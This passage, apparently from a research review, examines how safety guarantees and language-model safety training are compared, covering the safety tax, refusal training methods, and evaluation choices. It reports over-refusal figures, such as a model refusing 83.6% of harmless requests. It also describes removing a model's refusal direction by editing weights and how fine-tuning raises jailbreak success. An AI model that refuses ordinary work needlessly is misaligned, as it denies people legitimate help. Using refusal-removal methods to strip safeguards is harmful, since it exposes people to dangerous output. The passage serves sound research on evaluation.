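The strength of this guarantee depends on three probabilities that the user sets. With the values used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a run has at least a 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% probability of containing no violations. The guarantee would still hold if about one run in nine had a violation. Twenty-six runs without a violation would support the same limit, but collecting them means risking a violation in each, whereas the proof applies before the first run.

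The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Nobody can check this for a real machine, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it amounts to prior knowledge about the function. In later work on unusual measurement noise, they went back to assuming a known norm and relaxed the assumption about noise instead, requiring only that the user can draw random samples from the noise distribution.

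### What exactly does the guarantee limit?

Two methods can both have valid guarantees and still offer very different protection.

| What the proof limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | Some violations in every episode, or many in a few episodes |
| The chance of a violation at each query | A high chance of at least one violation in a long run |
| The chance of any violation in a run | A violation in a small share of runs |
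| Every step, with no exceptions | Harm that the constraint doesn't describe |
| The final policy only | Any number of violations during training |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) states its safety theorem per iteration, while the GoOSE theorem covers every setting the algorithm tries. If each of 100 queries has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one violation in the run is 63%. A 99% guarantee for the whole run is therefore much stronger than a 99% guarantee for each query.

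A method may also be trained to achieve more than its test can show. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, which learns from recorded data. FOCAL estimates for each state whether some policy could avoid violations at every future step. Where that seems possible, it trains the policy to earn more reward, and elsewhere to make future violations less severe.

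They report that FOCAL satisfied the cost limits on every task they tried from DSRL, the benchmark that divides a policy's cost by the limit. This tests total cost, so a policy can pass even if every episode contains unsafe steps. To show that FOCAL is safe at every step, they would need to report how many episodes had no violations.

FOCAL's theory shows how errors in the learned estimates affect training, and it limits the estimated danger of the actions that the policy learns to imitate, but it doesn't limit real violations. FOCAL has a stricter aim than a baseline that controls average cost, but its theory doesn't give it a stricter guarantee.

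Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, do prove a limit for every step. They work with large pretrained models that control robot arms. These models produce a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in several rounds. ActSafeGuard checks each adjustment against limits on, say, position and speed. If an adjustment would cross a limit, it scales the adjustment down by

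s = min(1, distance to the limit / size of the adjustment).

If a position is at 9, the limit is 10 and the model proposes an adjustment of 2, then the scaling factor s is 0.5 and the position ends at 10. A sequence that starts within the limits can therefore never leave them. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model has learned, but it does require the limits to define a region without dents or holes.

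This guarantee holds without exception, but only for the movements that the model commands, so a robot that follows them imperfectly could still exceed a limit. It also covers only the listed constraints, so an arm can respect every limit on position and speed and still knock over a glass.

Ma, Jin and colleagues report that 100% of steps were safe, as the proof implies. Their task success rates are more informative. With position limits, average success rose from 75.25% to 80.25% for one pretrained model and fell from 83.25% to 82% for the other. With speed limits added, the rates were 81.5% and 83%. The unconstrained models' success rates are identical under both sets of limits, which suggests that a task counted as a success even if the robot broke a limit.

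The study also tested two simpler safeguards, one that moves an unsafe action to the nearest allowed one and one that cuts it short. These can also enforce hard limits, so the guarantee is not an advantage of ActSafeGuard over them. Its claimed advantage is that the model trains with the safeguard in place and learns to work within it. With position limits, the simpler safeguards reached 74.75% and 77.25% on the first model and 76.25% and 79.5% on the second, all below ActSafeGuard's results.

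### What a paper must state before it claims the advantage

A paper that claims a guarantee its baseline lacks should first state what the proof bounds, over what period and with what probability. "Safe with high probability" is too vague because it could mean an 89% chance that a whole run has no violations or a 99% chance that each query is safe.

The paper should then list the assumptions and give the source of each number. A slope limit from a motor's data sheet supports a claim about that motor, but one that the researchers calculated from the test function supports only a claim about what the method could do with perfect knowledge.

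Researchers must also report whether their experiments used the values in the theorem. If they did not, the tested version has no guarantee, and researchers should list its violations in the same table as the baseline's, with the number of independent runs for each. If the theoretical version can run at all, they should include it as a separate method, as Fiedler and colleagues did with SafeOpt. Readers can then see what the guaranteed algorithm achieves and how often the faster version without a guarantee fails.

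Finally, researchers should check whether a simple addition would give the baseline the same guarantee. An unconstrained robot model has no guarantee on position, but a few lines of code that cut off excessive movements may provide one. If so, they should compare the new method with that version of the baseline, and the new method has to perform better.

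## How does the same choice arise in comparisons of language models?

A language model will help with many harmful requests unless its developers train it to refuse them. This refusal training serves as the safety constraint. A harmful answer is a violation, and performance is the model's score on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or science questions. Many developers also add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. Developers can switch off a filter without changing the model, much as researchers can switch off Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Removing refusal training is harder, because it takes either a copy of the model saved before that training or a further change to the trained model.

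These safeguards usually carry no safety guarantee. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, come closer than most, with a proof for their training method that

P(a filter rejects the model's answer) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ),

where δ measures how far the trained model still is from the answers it was trained on. If δ were 0.05, the filter would reject at most 4.9% of answers. But the proof doesn't show that training makes δ small on new requests, and a filter can miss harmful answers. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that their method reduces harm without eliminating it. The parallel with safe learning therefore holds for the design of comparisons but not for proofs.

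### The safety tax

Large reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability these models lose when they learn to refuse harmful requests, a loss they call the safety tax.

Their main test used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an ordinary chat model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed piece of thinking before each refusal, while the thinking in SafeChain is long. They then asked each trained model 1,000 new harmful questions and gave it three mathematics and science tests.

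| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model built from it | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below that of the original chat model. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

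Later work agrees that the safety tax exists but disagrees about whether it is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce it, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Lee and colleagues applied six safety methods to seven models, with more mixed results. Every method lowered the average reasoning score of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but raised that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 1.9 to 2.8 points.

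That rise is weaker evidence against the tax than it seems, because it comes mostly from GPQA. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.7% on GPQA before safety training, below the 52.3% scored by the Qwen3 model half its size. The average on the other three tests changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 points. An unusually low reference score can make safety training look beneficial, just as PPO's poor score on the box-pushing task made RCPO look better. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, every method lowered the reasoning score, by up to 4.8 points. Still, calling the tax "inevitable" is too strong, since Lee and colleagues' own method raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on all four tests.

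None of these losses is close to 30.9 points. This may be because Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whereas Huang and colleagues retrained all the weights. The tax may therefore depend as much on the training method as on what the model is taught.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the tax, which they define as

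tax = max(reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it, 0).

Their method trains on safety and reasoning examples together. At each step it calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, it replaces s with

s − (s · r / |r|²) r.

Suppose the safety change s is (1, −1) and the reasoning change r is (0, 1). The corrected safety change is (1, 0), which no longer works against the reasoning change. The correction is exact only for very small steps and protects reasoning only on the training examples, so the claim that it preserves reasoning needs support from test scores. Sun and colleagues report that models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters kept their general reasoning ability.

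When a model is trained on reasoning and safety examples together, its score before training is a lenient reference. In an invented example, a model scores 65 before training, 70 after training on the reasoning examples alone, and 66 after training on both kinds. The tax is zero by the definition above, even though adding the safety examples made the final score 4 points lower. Sun and colleagues use a stricter reference in their derivation, comparing each training step with a step on reasoning alone. Experimenters can make the same kind of comparison by training another copy of the model without the safety examples.

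### Giving a rival the same training data

Many safety methods train a model on refusals written by a larger model, but ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues propose, trains it on refusals it writes itself. The researchers add a note to each harmful request saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal, and a filter called Llama-Guard-3 discards unsafe results. The researchers then remove the note and train the model on the remaining refusals, together with its own answers to harmless requests. Because this text was already likely under the model, training on it should disturb the model's other abilities less than training on a larger model's refusals.

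For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained each competing method with the number of examples and training passes from its original paper. This respects the inventors' choices but leaves large differences in the amount of data. SafePath, which trains a model to start thinking about safety as soon as it sees a harmful request, used 400 examples. ThinkSafe took its requests from the SafeChain data, which has 40,000 examples. The researchers therefore also trained SafePath on the same requests as ThinkSafe, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

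| Method | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Combined average | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePath, own settings | 27.1% | 1.2% | 20.65% | 78.64% |
| SafePath, matched data | 14.7% | 2.0% | 11.50% | 78.39% |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 4.50% | 78.50% |

Lee and colleagues call the 4.50% and 11.50% average harm rates, but these figures combine three tests of harmful answers with one of needless refusals. The first column averages only the three harm tests. On both measures, ThinkSafe's rate was less than half that of the matched SafePath, and their reasoning scores were almost the same.

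Matching the data also cut ThinkSafe's lead over SafePath on the combined average by more than half, from 16.15 points with SafePath's own settings to 7.00 points. Lee and colleagues matched the data only for SafePath. Three other competing methods used just 1,000 examples each and might also have improved with more.

Llama-Guard-3 also judged the answers in the harm tests. This might have favored ThinkSafe, because the model had trained only on answers that Llama-Guard-3 approved. To check whether the choice of filter mattered, the researchers repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter. The combined average rose only from 4.50% to 5.05%, so ThinkSafe's advantage doesn't depend on using the same program as filter and judge.

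### Is an extra training stage unfair?

Later training can also weaken the effect of refusal training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained the chat model Llama 2 on reasoning problems and ordinary conversations. The model's reasoning accuracy rose from 41.6% to 66.0%, but the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from 6.1% to 61.2%.

Their method, ProCon, tries to prevent this by protecting the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers record the model's internal activity as lists of numbers and subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Strengthening activity along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. ProCon adds a penalty during training:

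total loss = ordinary training loss + α × (change in activity along the refusal direction).

A large α preserves refusals but limits learning of the new task. Du and colleagues therefore used a large α only in a warm-up stage and then trained normally. On Llama 2, this reduced the attack success rate to 20.5%, and reasoning accuracy was 66.4%.

The warm-up added about four passes through the data for the two Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, on top of the ten that ordinary training received. Du and colleagues argue that this extra training doesn't explain ProCon's better results, because longer training usually makes a model less safe. They also extended ordinary training to the same length and report that safety got worse while task performance didn't improve.

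This is a good answer to the objection that extra training alone explains the result. It doesn't settle whether the methods were tuned equally, because the best warm-up length differed greatly between models. A competing method that also has a warm-up stage, such as SWAT, would need equally thorough tuning on each model.

Du and colleagues did equalise another advantage. Their strongest version of ProCon also trains on 1,000 safety examples, so they gave SWAT the same examples. The attack success rates on Llama 3 show why this mattered:

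| | Without safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| SWAT | 31.4% | 11.0% |
| ProCon with warm-up | 37.9% | 9.2% |

SWAT was safer when neither method had the examples, and ProCon was slightly safer when both did. If only ProCon had been given the examples, it would have led by 22 points, almost entirely because of them.

### Equal harm rates and needless refusals

Comparing a safety-trained model with the same model before that training shows what the training improved and what it made worse. To find out whether another method would have had smaller drawbacks, researchers need to compare the model with models trained with other methods that have about the same harm rate, as in the matched comparisons in reinforcement learning.

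On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for instance, a rival method called STAR-1 had a harm rate of 14.1% and a reasoning score of 64.5%, while ThinkSafe had 24.9% and 67.6%. These numbers alone don't show which method is better. Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation, in which the model keeps producing new answers as it trains. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the two methods were similarly safe, with combined averages of 29.65% for ThinkSafe and 28.9% for self-distillation. Self-distillation had the higher reasoning score, 45.7% against 44.0%, but ThinkSafe was faster, training in about three hours instead of 37.2.

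Papers also have to report needless refusals alongside harm rates, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Lee and colleagues counted needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. After DirectRefusal training, the smallest Qwen3 model refused 83.6% of these requests. Huang and colleagues measured only harmful answers and reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how much indiscriminate refusal contributed to DirectRefusal's low harm rate of 0.8%.

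Combining the two kinds of error in one average doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the weight given to each. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers from 26.0% to 18.1% but raised needless refusals from 0.4% to 37.6%. Lee and colleagues' average, which gives needless refusals a weight of one quarter, rose from 19.57% to 23.00%, suggesting that training made the model worse. With a weight below about 17%, the average would have fallen, suggesting that training made the model better.

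Missing answers also need their own count. A reasoning model can reach its length limit before answering, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that this is not a successful refusal. If a model finishes 60 of 100 answers and 6 are harmful, the harm rate among its finished answers is 10%, not 6%. They also check the chain of thought separately, since it can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal.

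Two models with equal harm rates on one test may differ greatly on other kinds of request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with SafePath and with STAR-1. Both had a perfect safety score when the text contained the harmful request in one piece. When the model had to work out the request from scattered fragments, 18% of SafePath's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were unsafe. In Lee and colleagues' harm tests on the same DeepSeek model, however, STAR-1 was safer than SafePath.

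### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators are right to switch safeguards off when they want to know what a model can do. If a model refuses to help someone break into a computer network, for example, they learn nothing about whether it could. Refusals also may not last, as Du and colleagues' results on Llama 2 show, and someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. An estimate of the worst that could happen has to allow for both.

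*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) removes models' refusals for a different purpose, to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages. It compares each of four large open models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, with a copy whose weights were edited to remove the refusal direction, the same feature that ProCon protects.

A model edited to remove its refusal mechanism can serve as an imperfect reference when no copy from before the safety training is available. The edit leaves most of the model's abilities intact, but any damage it does makes the safety tax look smaller than it is. Other effects of safety training may also remain in the weights. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much the refusal mechanism reduces performance, which may differ from the full safety tax.

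A score measured with the safeguards off should not be presented as the released product's performance. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, but the released version refuses most of them and completes 5. The 60 matters to someone worried about stolen weights, but an ordinary customer can get the product to complete only 5. On harmless tasks, the same mistake makes a product look better than it is. For example, a developer could mix results from two versions of the model in Huang and colleagues' experiment, advertising the 63.4% reasoning score of one alongside the 0.8% harm rate of the other, which scored only 32.5% on reasoning.

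How people will use a model determines which settings count as part of the released product. Latif and colleagues add a safety instruction to the prompt while they train a model and remove it for testing, because people who download an open model may not include one. For such a model, the score without the instruction describes normal use. Latif and colleagues also found that switching on the chain of thought in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, although the weights were the same.
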